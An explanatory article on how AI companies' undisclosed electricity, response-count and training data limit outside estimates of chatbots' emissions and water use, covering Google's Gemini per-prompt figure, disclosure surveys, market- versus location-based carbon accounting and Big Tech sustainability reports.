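# Why AI companies' undisclosed energy and emissions data limits estimates of chatbots' environmental impact

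## What a chatbot footprint estimate needs to know

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini answers written requests with a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. The model runs in data centres, on servers with specialised chips called accelerators (GPUs or TPUs), which do most of the computing for AI. The servers use electricity, generating that electricity usually emits carbon dioxide, and cooling the buildings often takes water. A chatbot's environmental footprint is the sum of these effects over whichever stages of its life an estimate includes.

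Nobody outside the company running a chatbot can work out exactly what one answer emits. The figure depends on which data centre handles the request, which grid powers it and the time of day, and, as Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* explained, only the operating companies have all of this information. Axios' *AI's climate impact is still a black box* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google had shared no internal numbers on the energy their models need. Google has since published a figure for a typical Gemini request, which serves below as a worked example. Company-wide electricity totals are not a substitute because, as Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) pointed out, tech companies do not reveal what percentage of their energy use relates to AI.

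Outsiders can still estimate a chatbot's footprint by guessing the undisclosed inputs. The arithmetic is simple and not in dispute, so an estimate's reliability depends on how far off each guess could be.

### The calculation

For one response:

**emissions per response = (E ÷ N) × PUE × G + T + H**

- **E** is the electricity, in kilowatt-hours, that the chatbot's servers used over some period. It should cover the ordinary processors and memory that sit beside the accelerators, and also the machines that stand idle so that the service copes with busy periods.
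- **N** is the number of responses the chatbot gave in the same period.
- **PUE**, power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and power conversion add half as much again.
- **G** is grid carbon intensity: the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect) emitted per kilowatt-hour generated.
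- **T** is the response's share of training emissions. Training is the computation that produces a model before anyone uses it. Running the finished model to answer a request is inference, and the part of the formula before T covers only that. T equals all the training emissions divided by all the responses the model will give before its owner retires it.
- **H** is the response's share of embodied emissions, the emissions from making chips, servers and buildings, spread over their working lives.

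Google has the data to estimate the footprint of its own chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the electricity used by the machines serving Gemini by the number of prompts they handled. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the servers used about 0.22 watt-hours, and data-centre overhead brought that to 0.24. Google multiplied this by 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour to get 0.023 grams, then added 0.010 grams for its direct emissions and for making the hardware, for a total of about 0.03 grams, excluding training.

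An outsider doesn't know E or N, and has to estimate the energy of a response from its tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of one. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper that proposes a method for companies buying AI services, multiplies input tokens by one energy factor and output tokens by another about three times as large, because a model reads its input in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. The paper offers one set of default values for a large, efficient cloud operator and another for a provider about which the customer knows nothing.

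For a request with 375 input tokens and 125 output tokens on the average US grid (341 grams per kilowatt-hour), the efficient-operator defaults give about 0.15 grams of CO2e: 0.09 from electricity, 0.05 from training and under 0.01 from hardware. The unknown-provider defaults give about 0.54 grams, including 0.28 from electricity and 0.25 from training. Not knowing who runs the servers, or how well, therefore changes the estimate by a factor of three and a half, even without any uncertainty about which model answered.

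Some of these inputs affect an estimate much more than others. PUE does not vary enough to change an estimate much, since Google reports an average of 1.09 and the global industry average is 1.56. Embodied emissions are also minor, at 4–11% of the total in the white paper's example of a small company using a chatbot. The grid's carbon intensity matters more because it differs more than fivefold between US regions.

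The energy used by the response itself is even harder to estimate, because electricity per task varies more than a hundredfold across kinds of work. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, use around 30 times as much energy on average as ordinary ones. An agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may call a model from 5 to more than 50 times for one user request.

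An estimate also has to account for training. The white paper assumes 10,000 tonnes of training emissions spread over 100 trillion tokens, but no developer of a leading model publishes the number of tokens a model will serve. Training makes up 83% of the example company's footprint if the model serves a tenth as many tokens, and 5% if it serves ten times as many. The paper sensibly recommends reporting training on a separate line so that it doesn't obscure the better-known quantities.

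Water used on site, mostly for cooling, equals the servers' electricity times the data centre's water usage effectiveness, in litres per kilowatt-hour. Google's is 1.15, which gives 0.26 millilitres for the median Gemini prompt. That figure leaves out the water power plants consume to generate the electricity. Data centres and the power plants that supply them are often in different places, so a combined total can hide which river basin loses the water. Estimates also differ in whether they count all water withdrawn or only water consumed, meaning evaporated and not returned (about 80% of withdrawals in Google's case).

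### Who holds each input

The inputs are spread across several organisations. A chatbot's developer may own its data centres, as Google does, or rent servers from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing by the hour or by the token. A developer that rents servers may not have every number in the formula. The table below shows who usually holds each input, and draws partly on the disclosures that *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* asks providers to make.

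| Input | Who holds it | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|
| Server electricity for the chatbot (E) | Developer, or the cloud provider if the developer rents | No |
| Responses served (N) | Developer | No |
| Tokens per response | Developer | Partly: customers who pay by the token can see their own |
| PUE | Data-centre owner, often a cloud provider | Usually, as a company average |
| Where the request ran | Developer and cloud provider | Partly: business customers of a cloud provider can often see the region, chatbot users cannot |
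| Grid carbon intensity (G) | Grid operators and government agencies | Yes, as regional or national averages |
| Contracts for clean electricity | Data-centre owner | Partly, in company-wide reports |
| Training emissions | Developer | Rarely; Meta is the main exception |
| Responses over the model's lifetime | Developer, and only once it retires the model | No |
| Emissions from making a chip | Chip maker | Partly: Nvidia gives 164 kg of CO2e for an accelerator of its H100 class |
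| How long and how hard each chip works | Data-centre owner | Partly, as general accounting assumptions |
| On-site water use | Data-centre owner | Often, as a company average |

The public inputs are mostly the multipliers. The quantities to be multiplied, electricity and responses, are the ones that companies keep to themselves.

Grid averages are public, but they only describe power that comes through the grid, and data-centre owners increasingly generate their own. Roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to have on-site generation, with natural gas fuelling nearly three-quarters of that generation. The regional average is therefore the wrong figure to use for a chatbot running at such a site.

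### Two ways to count the emissions from electricity

Companies report emissions from their electricity by two methods. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company consumed the power. The market-based method uses the contracts and certificates the company bought, so a firm that pays for enough wind and solar power can report very low emissions wherever its servers are.

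Location-based and market-based emissions figures can differ greatly, as they do for Meta's Llama 3.3. This is an open-weight model, which means its files are public and outsiders can run and measure it, whereas a closed model is available only through its owner's service or a cloud provider's. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), the technical summary Meta published with the files, puts training emissions at 11,390 tonnes of CO2e by the location-based method and at zero by the market-based one. Both figures cover the same electricity. The market-based figure is zero because Meta buys renewable energy, which it says matches 100% of its electricity use.

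The 11,390 tonnes is the total for the earlier Llama 3.1 family, for which Meta (2024) listed 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes for the small, medium and large models. Meta seems to have carried the sentence with that total over to the newer summary, where the table just beneath it gives only 2,040 tonnes for Llama 3.3 itself. The Llama 3.3 row is also identical to the row for the medium Llama 3.1 model, so it may omit whatever extra training separated the two.

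This error has already spread to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which attributes the full 11,390 tonnes to Llama 3.3 and bases its 10,000-tonne training assumption on that figure. Using 2,040 tonnes instead would cut the default training share to about a fifth. Outsiders cannot tell whether that would be too low for a leading closed model, which could well take far more computing to train.

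Meta's numbers can be partly checked. Llama 3.3's 7.0 million GPU hours at 700 watts come to 4.9 gigawatt-hours, so 2,040 tonnes implies an emissions factor of about 416 grams per kilowatt-hour. It is harder to tell whether that factor is right. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about Llama 3.1, a reader complained that Meta's link to its method led to a paper that appeared to be about Google.

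The choice between location-based and market-based accounting also affects estimates for single responses. If Google had used its 2024 location-based factor of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of its market-based factor of 94, its emissions estimate for the median Gemini prompt would be about 0.09 grams rather than 0.03. The location-based figure is the better guide to what a response emits because it reflects the grid that supplies the servers. The market-based figure credits the company for clean-power purchases, which may or may not have led to new wind farms. Under the market-based method, a company could also assign all its clean-power certificates to its chatbot and report almost no emissions for it, without buying any more clean power.

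The rules behind market-based figures may tighten. At present a company can match its electricity use with clean power over a whole year, so solar power from a June afternoon can offset a data centre's use on a January night. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the main corporate emissions accounting standards, has proposed that companies match their use hour by hour with clean power from the same area, which would make it much harder to report zero emissions. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reported that only 22% of commenters, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured the idea. According to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), the group planned a second consultation for later in 2026 and expects to publish the new standard in 2027.

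Corporate reports sort emissions into three scopes, and the two methods above apply to the second. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, for instance from gas turbines it runs beside a data centre. Scope 2 comes from the energy it buys. Scope 3 is everything that its suppliers and customers emit, including the factories that make its chips. Emissions from the same electricity can therefore count as Scope 2 for the firm that runs the data centre and Scope 3 for a business that pays for the chatbot. This overlap is by design, but adding up different companies' totals counts some emissions twice.

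### Three meanings of "impact"

People who ask about a chatbot's impact may want to know the footprint of one response, the total for the whole service, or the effect of adding one more user. Each question needs a different calculation, and much of the public argument comes from answering one with a number that answers another.

The formula gives the average footprint of one response, with each response assigned a share of the footprint of idle machines, hardware and (if included) training. This average is suitable for comparing products if both figures have the same system boundary, which is the list of equipment and activities that a footprint figure includes.

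A chatbot's total footprint is easier to estimate in one respect, because it doesn't require a count of responses. The company can multiply all the chatbot's electricity by PUE and grid intensity, then add emissions from training and hardware. But when the chatbot shares servers with other products, it is hard to decide how much of the electricity to assign to it. Outsiders can't calculate the total by multiplying Google's 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts, because that figure is for the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of very demanding requests would pull up the mean, but a total has to include those requests. The total can also rise while the footprint per response falls, if more efficient responses lead people to send many more prompts.

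Someone deciding whether to stop using a chatbot needs to know how much one more user adds to emissions, which can be more or less than the average per user. In the short run an extra user adds less, because the company has already trained the model and bought the servers. Batching, the processing of many users' requests on the same chips at once, also lets a new request share computing that would have happened anyway. Over several years, though, steady growth in use leads AI companies to order more servers and power companies to build more plants. The relevant carbon intensity is then that of the new plants, known as the long-run marginal rate, which may be well above or below the grid's present average. Researchers rarely use this rate and disagree about how to calculate it. Even full disclosure by every AI company would not be enough to calculate an extra user's effect, because it depends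 on which power plants would have been built without the extra demand.

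## Surveys of what AI developers disclose

Several research teams have counted how often AI developers publish the data needed to estimate their environmental footprint. All found that most developers publish nothing about energy or emissions. Nearly all the disclosures they found concern training, so even when a developer scores well in these surveys, outsiders may still have to guess how much electricity its chatbot uses to answer people.

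### Direct and indirect disclosure

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, sorted 754 AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 by what their developers disclosed. Direct disclosure means the developer stated the model's energy use or emissions. Indirect disclosure means the developer published either the amount of computation used in training or the model's files, so outsiders could make their own estimates. The remaining models had no disclosure.

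Both kinds of disclosure are broad. A developer that metered its servers gets the same "direct" label as one that multiplied its chips' maximum rated power by a national average for the grid. The "indirect" label covers both the amount of training computation, which helps estimate only the training term of the formula, and the release of a model's files, which lets outsiders measure how much energy a response uses on their own machines. Neither of these indirect disclosures shows how much electricity the company's servers use or how many responses they produce.

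*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates training emissions by multiplying the number of calculations by the energy a chip uses per calculation, PUE, an allowance for restarts and delays, and grid carbon intensity. The result depends heavily on the chip. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations to train. An Nvidia A100, a common accelerator a few years ago, can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ a second while drawing 400 watts, so training GPT-3 on A100s running at full speed would use 112 megawatt-hours. The published figure is 1,287 megawatt-hours, over eleven times as much. OpenAI used an older, less efficient chip, and no chip runs at full speed for a whole training run. Even an exact figure for computation can therefore lead to a badly wrong estimate if the developer doesn't also name the hardware.

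### How published training figures rose and fell

Luccioni and colleagues took their models from a list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, Epoch calls a model notable if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had over a million monthly users or was historically significant. The list therefore includes image-recognition systems and other AI largely unrelated to chatbots.

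No developer on the list published energy or emissions figures between 2010 and 2018, when training took far less computing. About 17% of the models from those years came with enough information for an indirect estimate.

Interest grew in 2019, when Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the emissions from training several language models. Their highest estimate was 284 tonnes of CO2e, about five times what a car emits over its lifetime, fuel included. That estimate was for an automated search for a better model design, a much larger job than an ordinary training run. Their lowest was about 12 kilograms. "Five cars" nevertheless became a popular shorthand for the emissions from training an AI model, and Luccioni and colleagues still found it in 9 of the 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that they checked in April 2025.

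Google researchers had run the original search, so the company had the data to check the estimate. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google recalculated it and got a result 88 times lower, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. This is an extreme case, since Strubell's team had to reconstruct an unusual piece of work from a published description, but it shows how inaccurate even a careful outside estimate can be.

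Developers then began to publish more training figures. The table below gives some of the best-known, from lists by Luccioni and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. The last column shows emissions per unit of electricity used.

| Model (release year) | Who published the figure | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) | Grams per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (2019) | Google | 86 | 47 | 548 |
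| GPT-3 (2020) | Google researchers, not OpenAI | 1,287 | 552 | 429 |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, a research collaboration | 520 | 30 | 58 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Meta | – | 291 | – |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Meta | – | 1,900 | – |
| OLMo 2 13B (2024) | Ai2, a nonprofit | 157 | 101 | 643 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | Meta | 3,500 | 1,354 | 387 |

Training BLOOM used 40% as much electricity as training GPT-3 but caused only about 5% of the emissions, because it took place in France, where most electricity is nuclear. Finding this difference requires data on both electricity use and location.

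Even at its peak in 2022, direct disclosure of energy use or emissions covered only 10% of the year's notable models. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, more of the new models were commercial products, and by the first quarter of 2025 most notable models again had no direct or indirect disclosure. The decline could reflect a change in who builds notable models as well as growing secrecy among companies, and the yearly counts can't separate the two. Google's practice suggests that commercial value plays a part. It reported 1,248 tonnes of emissions from training its open-weight Gemma 2 models but has given no such figure for Gemini, the model behind its chatbot.

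Indirect disclosure has also become rarer, at least for the most capable models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) looked at a timeline of leading models in December 2026 and found none whose developer had reported its training computation. For almost all of the past year's leading models, researchers had not managed even a rough estimate. About half of all notable models also lack one. Where Epoch gives an estimate, it can be off by a factor of 30 or more, according to Bachler (2026) in *AI leaders say they want transparency*. An error of that size in training computation leads to a similar error in estimated training emissions.

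### Disclosure weighted by use

Most notable models have few users, so Luccioni and colleagues also looked at which models people were using. They used May 2025 data from OpenRouter, which lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Of the 20 most-used models, one had direct disclosure (Llama 3.3 70B) and three had indirect disclosure (DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Nemo). Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure handled 14%, and Llama 3.3 70B handled 2%.

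The 2% figure overstates how much useful information was disclosed. The only direct disclosure among the top 20 models was for Llama 3.3, and it was probably wrong, because the training total in that model's summary seems to belong to the earlier Llama 3.1 family. It also covered only training, so a customer who wanted to know the footprint of a response would still have had to measure or estimate the electricity used.

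OpenRouter's figures also represent chatbot use poorly, because they leave out everything people type into the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, as well as use by businesses that buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud provider. The figures are measured in tokens, so a programming tool that reads thousands of lines of code counts for far more than a person asking a short question. The paper's conclusion that most *users* of language models have no information about their impact therefore goes beyond the data, though I expect the true share for chatbots to be higher than 84%.

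The most popular apps run mainly on closed models, and as of May 2025 their developers had published no energy figures for them. Google has since released an energy figure for the median Gemini prompt, and the French developer Mistral has released one for a response from one of its models.

### What the largest companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies, not the popularity of their models, and covers far more than the environment. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored every item separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.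 Ten other companies that the team approached, including Microsoft and Baidu, which run their own chatbots, did not take part and have no score.

Nine of the indicators concern computing:

- the computation used in the final training run, and the total including experiments
- how long development took
- the type and amount of hardware
- who provided the computing
- electricity, carbon emissions and water for the final training run
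- how the company divides its computing among teams

Companies scored an average of 26% on these nine indicators. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, both scored 100%, and without them the average would be 12%. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero, and Google and xAI met one indicator each. The only indicator that most companies met was naming their computing provider, which is easy for a company like Google that provides its own.

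Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Among the big US technology companies, only Meta disclosed any. It reported greenhouse gas emissions from training Llama 4 of 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one.

Wan and colleagues also found that the models thought to have used the most computing had the least documentation. The ranking relies on Epoch's outside estimates because the developers don't publish the numbers, but the pattern is probably real. The two fully documented models were cheap to build. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7–8 million. Even a full score does not always mean that a company published every number, because since 2025 a company can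 earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

The larger problem for chatbots is that none of the nine indicators covers the energy used per response, so Google's figure for Gemini prompts did not help its score. Wan and colleagues consider such figures incomplete because they exclude training and because nobody can calculate a total without knowing how many requests the company serves. A separate indicator covers the amount of use, which is the N in the formula, but no company gave detailed statistics. This is arguably the most important gap the Index found.

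The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of that comparison is unsound because the researchers replaced 55 indicators, kept only 9 unchanged, made several others stricter and scored a different set of companies. The drop is nevertheless often cited as evidence that the industry is becoming more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, provides clearer evidence. In 2024 it disclosed its training computation, electricity use (570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours) and emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them.

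The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index seems to be the latest. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no later edition, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper from November, still relies on the 2025 one.

### Errors and mismatches in published figures

A count of disclosures includes every published number, whether or not it is right. Wang and colleagues checked some of the numbers on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, which added a field for training emissions to its model pages in 2022. Of 2,099,013 repositories (each a model's set of files), 2,422 had the field filled in and 126 had descriptions that mentioned energy or emissions, under 0.2% in total.

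That percentage is a little unfair, because many repositories are copies or compressed versions of other people's models. Wang and colleagues therefore removed duplicates and looked at the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. Of these, 292 (5.6%) had a usable emissions figure, 955 named the type of GPU, 15 gave electricity use and 5 gave the carbon intensity of the grid. Readers therefore cannot recalculate nearly any of the emissions figures.

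The 292 remained after the researchers discarded 46 of the original 338, or about one in seven, during quality control. They found clear mistakes, such as wrong units or typing errors, in 33 cases and implausible figures in the other 13. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, for example, was listed at 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times GPT-3's figure, although its training took about a hundredth of the computation. In kilograms, the number would roughly match GPT-3's emissions per calculation, so somebody may have confused the units. The model's page no longer gives the figure. At the other extreme, the page for a text-moderation model gave 0.04 grams, about as much as running one GPU for a second emits.

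Checks like these catch only gross errors, so a figure double the true value would look normal. Hugging Face has no closed models to check. The error rate for figures that companies publish about their own chatbots is unknown and could be higher or lower than one in seven.

Even correct figures may not be comparable, because developers count different sources of emissions. BLOOM's training emissions are 24.7 tonnes in Wang and colleagues' table and 30 in Luccioni and colleagues'. Both figures are correct, but the higher one includes the data centre's overhead. Adding the emissions from making the hardware would roughly double the training-only figure, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

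Many published figures also leave out experiments and cover only the final training run. IBM reported spending $10 million on Granite, with $2 million going to the final pre-training run, $2 million to earlier searches for good settings, $2 million to later training and its experiments, and $4 million to data. If electricity use roughly follows spending on computing, a figure for the final run would cover about a third of the total. The company Writer had a very different split, with about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development, so outsiders can't apply a standard correction.

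Researchers also make mistakes when collecting the figures. Luccioni and colleagues list Meta's first Llama 7B model at 356 megawatt-hours and 14 tonnes of emissions, which implies 39 grams per kilowatt-hour, about a ninth of the US average. Meta's paper on the model gives 36 megawatt-hours, which fits the 14 tonnes.

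## Company-wide sustainability reports

Companies that publish almost nothing about their AI models may still publish a lot of company-wide data. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each release a yearly sustainability report covering the emissions, electricity and water use of the whole business. They all follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and outside accountants review the main figures, so the data is better checked than most of the training figures on Hugging Face. However, readers can't use these reports to work out a chatbot's emissions because each company combines the figures for all its services.

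The parts of these reports that matter most for AI are Scope 2, which includes the electricity that runs the servers, and a Scope 3 category called capital goods, which includes making the servers and building the data centres.

### The latest totals

The table gives each company's headline total in millions of tonnes of CO2e. The headline totals use the market-based method for emissions from electricity, and the last column uses the location-based method.

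| Company | Period | Headline total | Change on previous year | Change on baseline | Total with location-based electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 14.5 | +18% | +81% on 2019 | 31.2 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 20.3 | +25% | +58% on 2020 | 30.4 |
| Amazon | 2025 | 80.9 | +16% | +58% on 2019 | 98.9 |
| Meta | 2025 | 11.9 | +45% | about +130% on 2020 | 21.7 |

Meta published its own location-based total. The other three totals in that column are sums of figures from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's 2025 data, Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*, and Amazon's sustainability report and assurance statement. The Google and Microsoft totals are slightly too low because both companies also use the market-based method for a small part of Scope 3.

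Many lists still give Meta's total as 8.2 million tonnes, its figure for 2024. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) used that figure in October, when it was the latest available. Meta released its 2026 report on 19 November, and *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reported that the total had reached 11.9 million tonnes. That is about 2.3 times the 2020 level, assuming Meta has not revised its figure for that year. Meta also said it was reconsidering its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030, which none of the other three has done.

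All four companies at least partly blame data-centre construction. Emissions from capital goods rose 44% at Microsoft, 43% at Amazon and 58% at Meta, and Google's supply-chain emissions rose 25%. Amazon's sustainability chief expects construction to keep increasing the company's footprint for years, according to McDonnell (2026) in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*. Under the Protocol's rules, a company counts all the emissions from making a server in the year it buys the server. Reported emissions are therefore much higher in a year of heavy construction than in the years when the servers are used, so dividing a yearly total by that year's chatbot responses would misstate the emissions per response even if the company did nothing but run a chatbot.

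### Why no chatbot figure comes out of them

Company-wide totals include many activities besides AI. Google's reviewed tables break its emissions down by scope, world region and type of gas, but not by product, so a single total covers Search, YouTube, advertising, Gemini and the customers of its cloud business. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy use at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) that most, if not all, of the industry's reports have "no line item for AI". Marketplace compared them to a restaurant receipt that gives only the total, without separating food from drink.

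Amazon's total is the least informative of the four for estimating chatbots' emissions. It includes delivery vans, aircraft, warehouses, Whole Foods shops and Kindle manufacturing, and it has no separate figure for Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI as customers that run large AI workloads on its infrastructure. Its total may therefore include some of the emissions from Claude and ChatGPT, depending on whether Amazon or its customers count the emissions from rented servers, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

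Even if a sustainability report listed AI separately, the figure would not isolate chatbots. Google uses AI models to select and filter advertisements, and PPC Land points out that Google's advertising auctions run in the same data centres as everything else. An AI total would combine these advertising systems with Gemini, the training of new models and whatever Google's cloud customers were running.

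Microsoft gives more geographical detail, including electricity and water use by data-centre location. Knowing where the servers are helps researchers estimate the carbon intensity of the grid, which is one input to the formula, but not the chatbot's share of the electricity at each site.

Company totals set an upper limit on a chatbot's energy use, but the limit is far too high to be useful. Google used 44 terawatt-hours of energy in 2025, nearly all of it electricity. If all of that had gone to Gemini prompts at the published median of 0.24 watt-hours each, Gemini would have answered about 500 billion prompts a day, or about 670 for each of the 750 million users that PPC Land gives for the app.

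The growth in Google's total electricity demand is not a reliable measure of how much electricity its AI uses. Demand rose 37% in 2025, or by roughly 12 terawatt-hours, but some of that increase came from ordinary cloud computing. AI also took over capacity that other services had previously used or had freed up by becoming more efficient. The increase could therefore be higher or lower than the growth in AI's own electricity use, and it leaves out the AI that Google was already running in 2024.

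The water figures have the same problem, and they also vary widely between companies. Google consumed about 41 billion litres in 2025 and Microsoft about 8 billion in its financial year, although their energy use differed by only 18%. Estimating one company's water use from the other's water use per kilowatt-hour would therefore give a badly wrong figure. Most of the reports also omit the water that power plants consume to supply the data centres. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, described Meta as the only tech giant to disclose it. Meta's direct water consumption fell 4% in 2025, while its estimate of the water behind its electricity rose 37%, so a report that gives only direct consumption can miss a large increase.

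### How accounting choices move the totals

Google's headline total of 14.5 million tonnes is its "ambition-based" footprint, which it uses to track its climate goals. The Protocol's standard method gives 18.8 million tonnes, so the headline total leaves out about 4.4 million, or nearly a quarter.

Part of the gap comes from things that Google considers peripheral, which according to ESG Dive include some food purchasing and some other goods and services that its parent company, Alphabet, buys. Omitting the food has little effect on a chatbot estimate. The rest of the gap comes from certificates that Google buys to offset some of its suppliers' electricity and some aviation fuel. Brandt (2026) acknowledges in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that this goes beyond what the Protocol currently recognises. The certificates matter more for chatbot estimates because the suppliers' electricity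 includes the power used to make chips and servers.

The choice of metric barely affects the trend, as the standard total has risen 82% since 2019 and the preferred one 81%, but it does affect comparisons. Google says that its products helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". That is true of the ambition-based figure, but the ratio is about 1.3 if the location-based total of 31.2 million tonnes is used. The avoided emissions are much less certain than the footprint because they are an estimate of what would have happened without products such as Google Maps' fuel-efficient routes.

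Google's claim that its operational emissions fell 2% also depends on the accounting method, because the figure covers Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions. By the location-based method, Google's electricity caused about 344 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour in 2025, almost the same as the 345 of a year earlier, while the company used 37% more electricity. Its location-based emissions must therefore have risen by more than a third. In Computer Weekly, a researcher at the Kairos Fellowship, a US nonprofit, accused Google of reporting only market-based emissions in the previous year's report. Google does publish both figures, at least in its reviewed tables, but its announcement uses the market-based one, which fell.

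The location-based and market-based methods differ most where a company buys the most clean power. Google's electricity use in North America caused 11.7 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 0.8 million by the market-based one. In Asia-Pacific, the figures were 2.2 million and 1.9 million. Asia-Pacific therefore accounts for 15% of Google's location-based electricity emissions but two-thirds of its market-based ones, so a company-wide average is a poor guide to the emissions from a request handled in either region.

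Microsoft's accounts show how quickly a market-based figure can change. A renewable energy certificate records that a generator produced one megawatt-hour of clean power. A company can get certificates through a power purchase agreement, which is a long-term contract to buy a wind or solar farm's output, or it can buy them on the spot market without the power. Certificates bought without the power are called unbundled, and they usually come from existing farms that would probably keep running anyway. In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying unbundled certificates on short-term deals, and it left them out of its accounts for the whole financial year.

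Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions then rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 million to 2.71 million tonnes, while its electricity use rose 24%. Scope 2 grew from nearly 2% of its footprint to 13%. Smith and Nakagawa (2026), in *Responsibly building the AI future*, attribute the 25% rise in Microsoft's total mainly to new data centres and to the pause in buying certificates, but do not say how much each contributed. As a rough estimate from the published numbers, the total would have risen by about 10% if Scope 2 had stayed at the same small fraction of location-based emissions as the year before. More than half of the reported increase therefore comes from Scope 2 accounting, and most of that is probably due to the pause in buying certificates.

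The effect on a chatbot estimate would be larger still. Microsoft's market-based emissions per kilowatt-hour rose from about 9 grams to 73 in one year, while the location-based figure fell from 334 to 325. An estimate of a response's emissions using the market-based average would have increased about eightfold, even if the chatbot used the same amount of electricity from slightly cleaner grids.

Microsoft deserves some credit for dropping a purchase that did little for the climate, even though this made its own numbers look worse. It still says it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy, but that figure includes the renewable share of ordinary grid power, and its contracts are not always for power generated where its servers are. Its market-based emissions were 1,232 tonnes in North America and 2.0 million tonnes in Asia. The company cannot easily fill the gap with new contracts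 because, according to S&P Global (2026), about half of the clean capacity it has signed up for is still in planning.

Microsoft's total also depends on the method used. Its headline figure of 20.3 million tonnes follows the company's own criteria, which subtract certificates for cleaner fuels and for the renewable electricity it matches to customers' use of its devices. The standard method gives 21.1 million tonnes. Microsoft has also restated earlier years, so the increases since 2020 in its previous reports no longer match its current data. Amazon changed its method from 2022 onwards, which makes its 58% rise since 2019 approximate. None of this is improper, but it can make comparisons of companies' headline totals quite misleading. Microsoft's footprint is 40% larger than Google's by headline totals, but slightly smaller when both are calculated with location-based electricity emissions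 and the standard Scope 3 rules.

### The proposed change to the Scope 2 rules

The current rules, which date from 2015, let companies match their electricity use with certificates over a whole year. Heatmap's *The Obscure Philosophical Battle That Could Reshape the Clean Energy Economy* explains that, under these rules, two companies that use the same amount of power and buy the same number of certificates can both report zero emissions from that power, even if one paid for a new wind farm on a coal-heavy grid and the other bought spare certificates from an old solar farm.

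The Protocol's working group began revising the rules in September 2024 and had a draft of its hourly, same-region matching rule by June 2025. Smaller companies could keep annual matching, and existing contracts would get some protection. The final standard is not due until 2027, so the 2015 rules still apply.

Supporters say the change would make companies' claims believable, since a factory in Maine could no longer claim to run on Texan wind power. Companies now buy a lot of solar certificates because they are cheap, and supporters expect hourly matching to push them towards better investments, such as batteries, geothermal power and other sources that work after dark.

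Opponents mostly accept that the present rules are poor, but fear that companies will respond to stricter ones by buying less clean power. An analysis by WattTime, an electricity-data nonprofit, found that the draft rules could raise emissions compared with the current ones if purchases fell. A café chain that uses a little power in each of hundreds of places would struggle to sign long-term contracts in all of them, and might turn to the spot market instead. This objection is much weaker for AI, because a large data centre uses enough power in one place to justify its own contract. Microsoft has also shown that a big buyer can give up spot certificates altogether.

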